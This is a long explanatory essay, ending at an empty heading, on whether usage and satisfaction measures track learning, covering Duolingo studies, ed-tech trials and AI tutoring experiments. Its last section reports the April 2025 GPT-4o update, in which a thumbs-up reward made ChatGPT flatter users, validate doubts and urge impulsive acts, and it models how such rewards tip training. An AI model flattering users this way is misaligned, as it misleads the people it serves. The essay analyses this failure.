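Duolingo's blog cites this study in support of Time Spent Learning Well and calls it independent. This overstates its independence, both because of the grant and because Plonsky had already co-written several of the company's research reports. The findings support only part of the formula. Stories and extra practice had little relationship with gains, which supports giving more weight to lessons on the main course, although stories on the path now count in full. But lessons completed predicted gains better than minutes did, so the study is weak support for measuring path lessons in minutes.

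In *The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge*, Smith, Jiang and Peters (2024) followed 48 Spanish learners for three months. Jiang worked at Duolingo. After about 27 hours of study, participants had improved in every skill tested, including speaking and writing. Those who completed more sessions, answered more accurately and had a better experience with the app tended to improve more, though people may also enjoy an app more because they are making progress.

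González-Fernández and de la Viña compared 221 Duolingo users with 116 people taking classes at a public language school in Spain. All were Spanish-speaking adults with basic English who had chosen for themselves whether to use the app or take classes. The researchers paid each Duolingo user €100 and gave the school €700 for materials. About 38% of each original group, 207 people in total, dropped out after taking the first test. After sixteen weeks, both groups had made small gains. Once the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the Duolingo users scored higher in grammar and in recognizing words, and the classroom students scored higher in listening.

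The adjustment matters because the Duolingo users started with much higher grammar and vocabulary scores. Without it, the classroom students gained slightly more on the word-recognition test (8.5 percentage points against 7.6). Since people chose their own group, we can't be sure which comparison is fairer. Weekly study time didn't predict gains, but this is weak evidence, since the researchers had to rely on participants' rough estimates because of technical problems with the app's usage records.

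The Duolingo users also misjudged what they had learned, much like the Harvard physics students. Sixty percent named listening as the skill they had improved most, yet their average listening score rose only from 63% to 65%. Their grammar and word recognition scores rose by about three times as much or more. If the company relied on learners' opinions, it might conclude that its listening exercises needed the least work.

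People who keep using Duolingo do learn, but the minutes they spend are an inconsistent guide to how much. Time Spent Learning Well addresses some of the worst distortions in the earlier measures, but it is still a measure of time. Duolingo says its A/B tests aim to improve learning as well as retention and revenue. But according to *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026), von Ahn told investors in November 2026 that the tests had mainly improved retention. The company's August letter gives a figure for retention but none for learning. In 2021, Portnoff and colleagues suggested using Review Exercises to compare what the two groups in an A/B test have learned, which would provide a figure for learning.

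## Trials that raised the use of learning software

Duolingo's emphasis on retention helps learners only if extra use makes them learn more. Researchers can check this by raising use for a randomly chosen group of students and then testing everyone. They have tried this with phone messages, prizes, human helpers and supervised computer sessions.

### The "5 percent problem"

Makers of mathematics software often report how much students gained if they used the program as recommended, which is weaker evidence than a trial provides. Laurence Holt collected several such results in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024). These students gained 0.26 SD with Khan Academy, a free website with video lessons and exercises, and between 0.14 and 0.22 SD with three competitors. Most of these gains would count as large by Kraft's standards. But Khan Academy recommends at least 30 minutes a week,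 and only 4.7% of students in its study of 99 school districts used it that much. Holt reports similarly low shares for the other products.

If those students gained 0.26 SD and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain would be

0.047 × 0.26 = 0.012 SD

which hardly any school would notice. (Lighter users may well have learned something, so the real average could be higher.)

Even the 0.26 SD may not be due to the software. Heavy users practiced a lot because they, their parents or their teachers decided they would, and they might have done just as well with a workbook. In Washington, DC, the students who used the program Zearn most were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas, though other studies, including Khan Academy's, did not find this pattern. Another study found that heavy users of Zearn were more likely to believe they could improve at mathematics. The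 researchers credited the program, but Holt points out that students who already believe this may practice more.

Randomized trials avoid this problem. In Pane's trial of Zearn in Texas schools, the estimated effect was enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd or 54th, but it wasn't statistically significant.

Software can also discourage the students who need it most. Holt describes a classroom where the program counted explanatory videos as hints and deducted points for watching them, so few students watched any.

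### Streak messages and a reading contest

Use of an app can grow in *reach* (the share of people who use it at all) or in *amount* (how much each user does). *Streaks to Success* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) measured both among 60,000 children in Peru, in grades four to six, who had used a mathematics app called Conecta Ideas during the school year. For six weeks of the 2022 summer break, the app offered 30 new exercises a week, which no teacher required.

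The researchers randomly assigned 24,000 children to get no messages in those weeks and 12,000 to each of three groups that got messages. The first group got a generic reminder every Monday. The other two got the same reminder plus a second message on Thursdays. For one group, the second message was a personalized reminder, with congratulations for children who had finished. For the other, it was about the child's streak of completed weeks, much like Duolingo's daily streaks.

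| | No messages | Generic reminder | Personalized reminder | Streak message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the app at least once | 5.3% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| Weeks active, among those who opened it | 32% | 34% | 39% | 41% |
| Exercises attempted, all children | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Personalized reminders did more to increase the number of children using the software, while streak messages did more to increase how much each user did. Both doubled the number of exercises attempted. The comparison of use per child is less reliable, because each kind of message brought in different children. Aulagnon and colleagues found no sign that children gave up after breaking a streak. Khan Academy had dropped its own streak feature in 2021, partly because it worried that they would.

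Only 1,503 children took the mathematics test at the end. Those who had received streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 SD higher than those who had received no messages, with a standard error (SE) of 0.05 to 0.07. The standard error measures the likely size of the chance error in an estimate. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the streak group probably did better than the group without messages. But its scores didn't differ significantly from those of the other message groups, so we can't say that children learn more from streak messages than from plain reminders.

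The size of the gain may also be overstated. The streak messages made children more likely to take the test (about 3.0% did, against 2.3% without messages), so the two sets of test takers may have differed in motivation, though their earlier mathematics results were similar. The test also closely matched the exercises. Over nine in ten children in the streak group never opened the app during the six weeks, so the average gain across all 12,000 must have been far smaller.

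A further check gives better evidence that children learned from the practice itself. Each week's exercises covered one topic, and children didn't know in advance which it would be. Those who had opened the app in geometry week, for example, did better on geometry than children who had been active for as many weeks but missed that week. Across topics, the advantage was 0.15 SD (SE 0.04). There was no such difference on a test taken before the six weeks began.

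Prizes can raise use too. *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 138 schools in India, with about 9,300 children, to enter a contest or not. The children used Freadom, an app with short illustrated stories in English. The contest ranked children on a leaderboard by the number of stories they finished, and the top 1,000 won a set of books. During the contest, children in the contest schools finished an average of 0.96 more stories (SE 0.32) than children in the other schools, who averaged 2.1.

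Over the following twelve weeks, with no prize on offer, they still finished 0.30 more stories each (SE 0.14) than children in the other schools, who finished 0.40. This is some evidence against the fear that prizes destroy children's own interest in reading. The increase is 75%, but it amounts to less than a third of a story per child.

Nobody tested the children's reading, and the closest substitute was the difficulty of the stories they finished. Children in the contest finished more stories above their grade level, but these didn't make up a clearly larger share of what they read, so they may just have read more of everything. Agrawal and colleagues call the lack of information about learning a salient limitation. Their results support the contest as a way to increase reading in the app, but don't show whether the children's English improved.

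### Supervised practice in schools

Larger increases in use have come from putting practice on the school timetable. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, government boarding schools had free access to Khan Academy and training for their teachers, yet only 44% of registered students used it at all in 2023–24. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, then randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to receive a supervisor for 31 weeks. The supervisors made sure every class had two sessions a week. They also chose exercises, dealt with technical faults, kept students off games, and gave out medals and earphones for regular practice.

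Students in these schools averaged 47.4 minutes a week on Khan Academy, against 7.2 minutes in the others. An independent agency wrote the mathematics tests, and outside staff proctored them. Scores were 0.44 SD higher in the schools with supervisors (SE 0.10), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 67th percentile.

That estimate leaves out six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the first test. Four of them had been assigned a supervisor and later dropped out of the program, so leaving them out probably inflates the estimate. Including all six comes closer to an intention-to-treat comparison, and the gain is still large at 0.33 SD (SE 0.11).

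Between 42% and 60% of registered students, depending on the group and the sample, have no final score. The shares were similar in schools with and without supervisors, but nobody knows how the missing students would have scored. Agarwal also works for Khan Academy. Extra practice is unusually easy to organize in boarding schools, where students are present all day.

A trial in Tennessee produced a smaller gain. For *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) worked with 18 middle schools over two school years and randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In the chosen grades, they spent those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that runs on a large language model. The other grades continued their usual practice, which included other mathematics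 software in 14 of the 18 schools.

Students assigned to the program spent about 31 more minutes a week on Khan Academy. Their scores were 0.020 SD higher in the first year (SE 0.035), which could easily be chance, and 0.084 SD higher in the second (SE 0.041), when students practiced more. Combining both years gives an effect of 0.062 SD per year (SE 0.035), just short of significance at the 5% level. A separate analysis of gains within each school term found a significant effect of 1.3 percentile ranks. The researchers also planned to use the state mathematics test, but those results weren't ready when the paper was published in August 2026.

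Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, argues that the number to remember is 0.14 SD. Oreopoulos and Low do report this figure, as the implied effect of a full year in the program. Many students caught up and left the remedial sessions, and in the second year the assigned students spent only about 60% of their terms there. Dividing the effect by that share gives

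0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14 SD

The division assumes that students benefited only while they were in the sessions. If they kept some benefit after leaving, 0.14 SD is too high. Khan describes this figure as the result for students who stayed all year, but the researchers avoided that comparison because the students who improve most leave the sessions. He is right, though, that the trial compared Khan Academy with other teaching and software, so it doesn't measure the benefit over no practice.

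### AI tutors that students rarely used

The Tennessee trial was meant to test an AI tutor, Khanmigo, but it mostly tested practice. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. This is a sensible precaution, because students in a Turkish trial did worse on a later exam after practicing with an unrestricted chatbot. Students in Tennessee could open Khanmigo with one click during every exercise. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages from 563 students in the second year to records of their exercises.

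Although 96% of these students messaged Khanmigo at least once, many didn't use it often. The median student messaged it, whether to ask for help or to answer its questions, on a third of the days they practiced and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A school that checked only how many students had tried the tutor would have missed this low use.

Most of the messages were brief. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13% were things like "idk" or requests for the answer. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, because they are a natural response to a tutor that asks questions. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students didn't message the tutor more often. It has since redesigned the product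 to make Khanmigo part of the practice, but this trial ended too early to test the new version.

The gain in Tennessee was about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor had estimated gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the most productive classrooms. Practice alone could therefore explain the whole improvement. But no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the tutor may have contributed a little.

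Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tried to get children to use an AI reading program more by giving them human tutors. They ran trials in two US school districts, one after school with 174 children and one in school with 181. Every child was supposed to use the program for two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some children to do this in small groups with a tutor, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. The tutors were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

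Without a tutor, only 61% of children in the after-school district and 53% in the in-school district ever used the program. Tutors didn't clearly change these shares, but they raised weekly use by 1.0 minute from an average of 2.2 (SE 0.6) after school, and by 4.4 minutes from 5.2 (SE 1.9) in school. Children with tutors also read 71% more stories after school and 80% more in school. Their reading scores were slightly lower, by 0.05 SD (SE 0.09) after school and 0.13 SD (SE 0.14) in school, but neither difference was statistically significant.

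These results don't show whether the program works or whether more use of it helps, because the tutors raised use so little. The program's maker recommends 30 minutes a week, and the tutors added a *total* of about 22 minutes in one district and 98 minutes in the other. If reading improved as fast as mathematics did in Tennessee, 98 minutes would raise scores by about 0.01 SD. With so few children in that district, an estimated effect had to reach about 0.28 SD to be statistically significant. Carly Robinson told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

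The researchers don't know why so many children didn't use the program. Some children may have found it dull, and some teachers may have assigned other work. Among children without a tutor, those who used the program were more likely to be strong students already. This is a small-scale example of the self-selection that Holt describes.

### When more practice led to more learning

The table sets the extra use in each trial against the change in test scores.

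| Trial | Extra use per student | Change in scores (SE) |
|---|---|---|
| India, reading contest | About 1 story | Not tested |
| US, AI reading program after school | 22 minutes | −0.05 SD (0.09) |
| US, AI reading program in school | 98 minutes | −0.13 SD (0.14) |
| Peru, streak messages (test takers only) | About 38 exercises | +0.13 to 0.17 SD (0.05–0.07) |
| Tennessee, first year | 5.7 hours | +0.02 SD (0.04) |
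| Tennessee, second year | 10.8 hours | +0.08 SD (0.04) |
| Uttar Pradesh, all schools with final tests | 17 hours | +0.33 SD (0.11) |
| Uttar Pradesh, without suspected cheating | 21 hours | +0.44 SD (0.10) |

Scores clearly rose only in trials where students did substantial extra practice. More use did not clearly lower scores in any trial, though the reading trials were too small to rule out modest harm.

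Hours of use only partly explain why the trials' results differed. An extra hour was associated with a gain of about 0.02 SD in Uttar Pradesh, more than twice the gain in Tennessee. One likely reason is that the Indian supervisors also improved the quality of practice, since students with a supervisor mastered about one more skill per hour. Another is what the extra use replaced. In Tennessee, the comparison students were also practicing mathematics, often on similar software. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier Indian program that raised scores when students used it in addition to their lessons and lowered them sharply when students used it instead of lessons. In Brazil, replacing one mathematics class a week with Khan Academy had no effect.

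More practice can also stop helping. In *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning* (2023), Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues report a trial with about 6,000 third-graders in Russia, in which mathematics software replaced some ordinary homework. Using the software for 45 minutes a week helped, but students assigned 90 minutes did no better than those assigned 45. A company that judged the change from 45 to 90 minutes by use would consider it a great success.

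The amount of work students complete may predict learning better than the time they spend. Among the Tennessee students who were assigned to Khan Academy, those who mastered more skills each week had higher scores at the end of term, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. Minutes of practice and conversations with Khanmigo predicted nothing beyond what the number of skills did. Sudina and Plonsky found a similar pattern for lessons and minutes on Duolingo. Neither result comes from random assignment, so quick learners may both master more skills and do better on tests.

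## What AI help during practice did to later unassisted tests

The number of exercises a student completes is a useful guide to learning only if the student did the work, and an AI assistant can do all of it. Researchers have therefore let some people practice with AI, then given everyone the same test without it.

### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

The best-known of these trials is the Turkish one that made Khanmigo's refusal to give answers look sensible. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran it with nearly a thousand students at one high school. The study sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades and reviewed material that teachers had already taught. In each session, students first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook to hand, then took an exam with no help at all. The researchers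 randomly assigned classes to practice in one of three ways:

- with *GPT Base*, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4
- with *GPT Tutor*, which used the same model but had instructions, written with input from teachers, to give hints and hold back the full solution
- without AI

| | Practice score, relative to no AI | Exam score, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower (−0.19 SD) |
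| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same (−0.01 SD) |

The figures in standard deviations come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). One standard deviation on this exam was 27.7 points out of 100, so the students who practiced with GPT Base scored about five points lower. That difference is as large as 17% of the average score because the average was low, at around 31.

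Students who used GPT Tutor scored highest in practice, followed by those who used GPT Base and then those who had only the textbook. On the exam, the GPT Tutor and textbook groups tied and the GPT Base group scored lowest. Someone judging by practice scores would have picked the better chatbot but wrongly concluded that students would learn more with either one than by working alone.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report that students with GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it, while those with GPT Tutor more often asked for help with a step or tried an answer of their own. Students also copied GPT-4's mistakes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Copying is a likely explanation for the lower exam scores, since nearly all of the loss disappeared with GPT Tutor, which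 held back solutions. But GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input, so better hints may also have helped.

The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, so a survey at the end of the session would not have revealed the problem.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models get far fewer school mathematics problems wrong. Students using a newer chatbot would therefore suffer less harm from copying wrong answers, but they would also have less reason to check an answer or work one out themselves.

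### A physics tutor at Harvard

Another trial from the same period had a much better result. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 Harvard students about surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. Each student had one lesson in an active class and the other at home with an AI tutor. According to Liang's summary, students learned over twice as much from the AI lessons, in less time, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated. Students rated their own engagement, so this measure is closer to satisfaction than to minutes of use. Miller and Kestin describe the learning gains as "approaching a standard deviation". Active classes were a demanding comparison, because students in the earlier Harvard experiment had learned more from them than from polished lectures.

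The tutor was much more structured than an open chat window. It took students through the same activities as the class, using the feedback notes Kestin had prepared for his own teaching. According to the public broadcaster KQED, it also had instructions to make students think and try a problem before it revealed the answer.

The two trials also compared AI help with different alternatives. In Turkey, the alternative was practicing alone on familiar material, while at Harvard it was a class on new material, where students have more need of explanations. The Harvard students who used AI at home could also go at their own pace, while the class had to move together. Kestin and colleagues had no group that used an ordinary chatbot or worked through the same materials without AI, so the AI group's advantage may be partly due to the pacing and the well-prepared lesson. Both teams tested students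 right after practice, so the timing of the tests doesn't explain the different results, and neither trial shows what students remembered a month later.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Adults also learn through practice at work, often while trying to finish something. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this kind of learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, as part of a research program at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to finish as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

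The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary of the research, *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The loss was larger than in the Turkish trial, though reports give both as "17%". The Turkish figure is a percentage of the other students' average, while the figure here is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's average.

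Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six styles of use.

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
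| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The other twelve averaged about 69%, about the same as people without AI. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and more curious or skilled programmers may have asked for explanations more often. The groups are also far too small to tell which of the higher-scoring styles is best.

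The four people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code each sent 5 to 15 messages. They had the longest sessions and the lowest scores. A company that judged its assistant by time spent or messages sent would count them among its most engaged users.

The gap between people who had worked with AI and those who had worked alone was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those working alone ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may explain why. This suggests that people can miss some of the most useful practice when a session goes more smoothly.

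### Hints, explanations and finished answers

The harm in these two trials isn't typical. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomized trials in which students practiced with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, practicing with AI raised scores by 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The tools ranged from open chatbots to guided tutors, which may help explain why the results varied so much.

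Their own trial shows that even an ordinary chatbot can help. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and about 70% of that group did, nearly all with ChatGPT. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, the group with access scored 0.28 SD higher. A week later it was still 0.21 SD ahead, just short of statistical significance. Some students with AI access admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and leaving them out cuts the first gain to 0.15 SD, but nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

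Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9%, perhaps half a dozen people, used it only to write for them. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 SD above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write unaided.

Such comparisons may again reflect who chooses to delegate. Better evidence comes from trials that give people the same AI and randomly steer some of them toward using it to learn. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, steering raised later scores:

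- by 0.18 SD in the Turkish trial, where the tutor held back answers
- by 0.22 SD with written guidance
- by 0.13 to 0.14 SD when students had to take notes
- by 0.78 SD with a structured sequence of prompts, in a trial with only 95 students

In another trial, written guidance stopped some students from pasting questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam scores. In the sixth trial, students learned no more from a tutor that gave hints than from ordinary ChatGPT. Holding back answers seems to help more often than not, but it doesn't guarantee learning.

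*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes further trials that fit this pattern, with 1,222 participants in all. AI help improved participants' performance while they had it but lowered their unassisted performance afterwards by about 0.42 SD, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

The Middlebury trial also didn't capture the effect of finishing early, one of the main attractions of AI, because students with and without AI worked for about 33 minutes. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 participants, people without AI spent 11.4 minutes on the last of three tasks, and people with AI spent 5.9. Right afterwards, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those with it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with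 4% of the others. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same as them.

Most of these trials used models that are now old. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no clear difference in learning between model versions, but the versions it discusses are ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The newer *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring last summer, adding new AI tutors as they became available. Students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones. Each AI tutor was a model with one set of instructions for planning the lesson and another for teaching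 it.

In *Building AI companions prioritise learning over performance*, Khosravi and colleagues (2026) propose that developers go beyond prompting ordinary models to act as tutors and build "learning companions" that adapt to each student and aim for lasting understanding. Hardman, in *From AI Tutors to AI Study Mates*, summarises their starting point as the failure of AI tutors to help students learn, as opposed to perform. This is too strong as a general claim. Kestin's team built its successful tutor through "content-rich prompt engineering", according to the preprint *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, and the *StudentBench* tutors were simpler still. Companions might do better over a whole course, but showing this would require a direct comparison with prompted tutors.

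### Whether learners' ratings revealed the difference

Two recent trials compared learners' reactions with unassisted scores on a larger scale. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) describes the first, in which 275 students at the university did a programming exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave only hints, or with ordinary web resources. Both AI groups did better on the exercise and felt less frustrated than the web group, but only the hint tutor made students more motivated. On a supervised test without AI, neither AI group showed more learning than the web group.

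Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, and randomly chose which classes, with 7,200 students in total, got the tools immediately and which got them a term later. Instructors built practice tutors, simulated clients for students to interview, and coaches that asked questions, and most of them required students to try a problem before seeing the answer. Exam scores, mostly from supervised paper exams, rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD. Course ratings fell by about 0.1 SD (SE 0.1) and recorded engagement fell by 0.05 to 0.07 SD (SE 0.10 to 0.14), but either change could be due to chance.

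| Trial | How learners with AI felt | Unassisted scores, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | Didn't think they had learned less | −0.19 SD |
| Programmers, GPT-4o assistant | Enjoyed the task, but rated their learning lower | −0.74 SD |
| Munich, ChatGPT | Less frustrated | −0.01 SD |
| Munich, hint tutor | Less frustrated and more motivated | −0.07 SD |
| Middlebury, mostly ChatGPT | Enjoyed the task 11% more, but rated their knowledge no higher | +0.28 SD, and +0.21 SD a week later |
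| 19 universities, instructors' tools | Rated courses about the same | +0.26 to 0.32 SD |

Enjoyment was a poor guide to learning in these studies. Learners enjoyed working with AI at Middlebury, where they learned more, and in the programming trial, where they learned less. Learners' ratings of how much they had learned were a better guide in the programming trial, where the group with AI gave lower ratings and scored lower. But such ratings would not have revealed the loss in Turkey or the gain at Middlebury.

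Course ratings and activity records would have given the 19 universities no reason to keep the new tools. But when students were asked about the tools directly, 16 said the AI had made the course better for every one who said it had made it worse. This agrees with the exam results, but only 41% of students in those classes answered the survey, and students in Munich also found AI helpful without learning more from it. Li and colleagues also cannot say how much of the gain came from AI itself, since the instructors had put new thought and effort into their courses.

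In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), preference and learning also agreed. People who studied with AI scored 56% on a later exam, against 48% for those who used traditional resources. AI was also the participants' most popular choice of study aid. However, the researchers note that differences in engagement between the groups biased the scores in favor of AI.

### If the tool will always be available

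Someone could object that unassisted tests measure the wrong thing. Few people can find a square root by hand, and it hardly matters, because they have calculators. If programmers will always have an AI assistant, an employer may learn little about the work they will do from a quiz taken without one.

Bastani and colleagues reply that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less, so that they could still fly when it failed. They add that it is hard to predict which tasks an AI will get wrong, so users have to check its work, and people who never learned the skill may be unable to. This argument was strong for mathematics with GPT-4 and is weaker for the same problems now, but it remains strong wherever mistakes are costly and hard for a beginner to spot.

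Shen and Tamkin accept part of the objection. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search or by asking an AI. They tested whether people could read code, find errors in it and understand the ideas behind the library, which are the skills a person needs to supervise an AI that writes the code. Better models will reduce the need for supervision, but someone still has to notice when a program runs well but does the wrong thing.

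Some skills also matter because others build on them. A student who lets a chatbot solve every linear equation will struggle to follow a calculus lesson, even with the chatbot open, because she won't recognize the steps. And students can't use a chatbot in some settings, such as a supervised exam, a job interview or a conversation in Spanish.

The objection holds best when the person only wants the result, the tool produces it reliably, and nothing else depends on being able to do it alone. If someone needs a letter translated once a year, it makes sense to check that the letter is accurate, but testing their grammar afterwards would be pointless. For people who regularly work with AI, the most relevant test might be a new task done with the tool. The trials in Turkey, Munich and Middlebury all tested people without it, so they can't show whether those who had practiced alone would also have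 got more out of an assistant.

It isn't always easy to tell whether someone is using AI to work or to learn. Khosravi and colleagues separate the two, but the education writer Stephen Downes thinks they may overstate the distinction. The programming trial supports him, since its participants had to finish a job and learn a library at the same time. Two people can ask an assistant for the same code, one to get a task done and the other to be able to write it next time, and both may give the answer a thumbs up if it works.

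## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had been collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users for a couple of years. In April 2025, it added them to the training of GPT-4o as an extra reward. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two explanations, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

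### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many soon complained that it praised them too much. One person wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that it called users "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine." Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential." More worryingly, the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI.

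Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI chose the late-March version to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding.

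### How OpenAI trains and reviews an update

According to OpenAI, staff start with a pre-trained model and train it on examples of ideal answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own answers. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Staff test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them into one candidate.

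The candidate model goes through safety tests and offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. Experienced staff also chat with it, which they call a "vibe check." Finally, a small number of users try it in an A/B test that compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

### How a thumbs-up reward could tip the balance

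OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its "primary reward signal," which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody alters the primary signal. Suppose training combines two rewards, with a weight w on the new one:

combined reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

A user asks whether a weak business plan is ready for investors, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The scores in this example are invented.

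| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined, w = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combined, w = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once w passes one third, because the two answers differ by 0.4 on the thumbs reward and only 0.2 on the primary reward. At that point the primary reward still has twice the weight of the thumbs reward. Training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so even a small advantage can change how the model usually answers.

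Testing each change separately can miss the problem. With w at 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.08. If two other changes each add 0.05 to the flattering answer's score, none of the three changes alone would put the flattering answer ahead, but all three together would. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened with its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, which had each looked beneficial alone. The company has seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

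### The checks before launch

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behavior |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | None in the release process |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users, and that the winner was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back the next day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI, much as it is at Duolingo.

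The two sources differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal testing. The difference matters because managers can dismiss a vague feeling more easily than a named problem.

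A sycophancy test would have given the testers numbers to cite. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company hadn't made their work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test reacted positively, and now says this was "the wrong call." Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the staff who had tried the model. That seems right in this case, though we don't know how often the same testers had raised doubts about updates that turned out fine.

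### Why the A/B result was weak evidence

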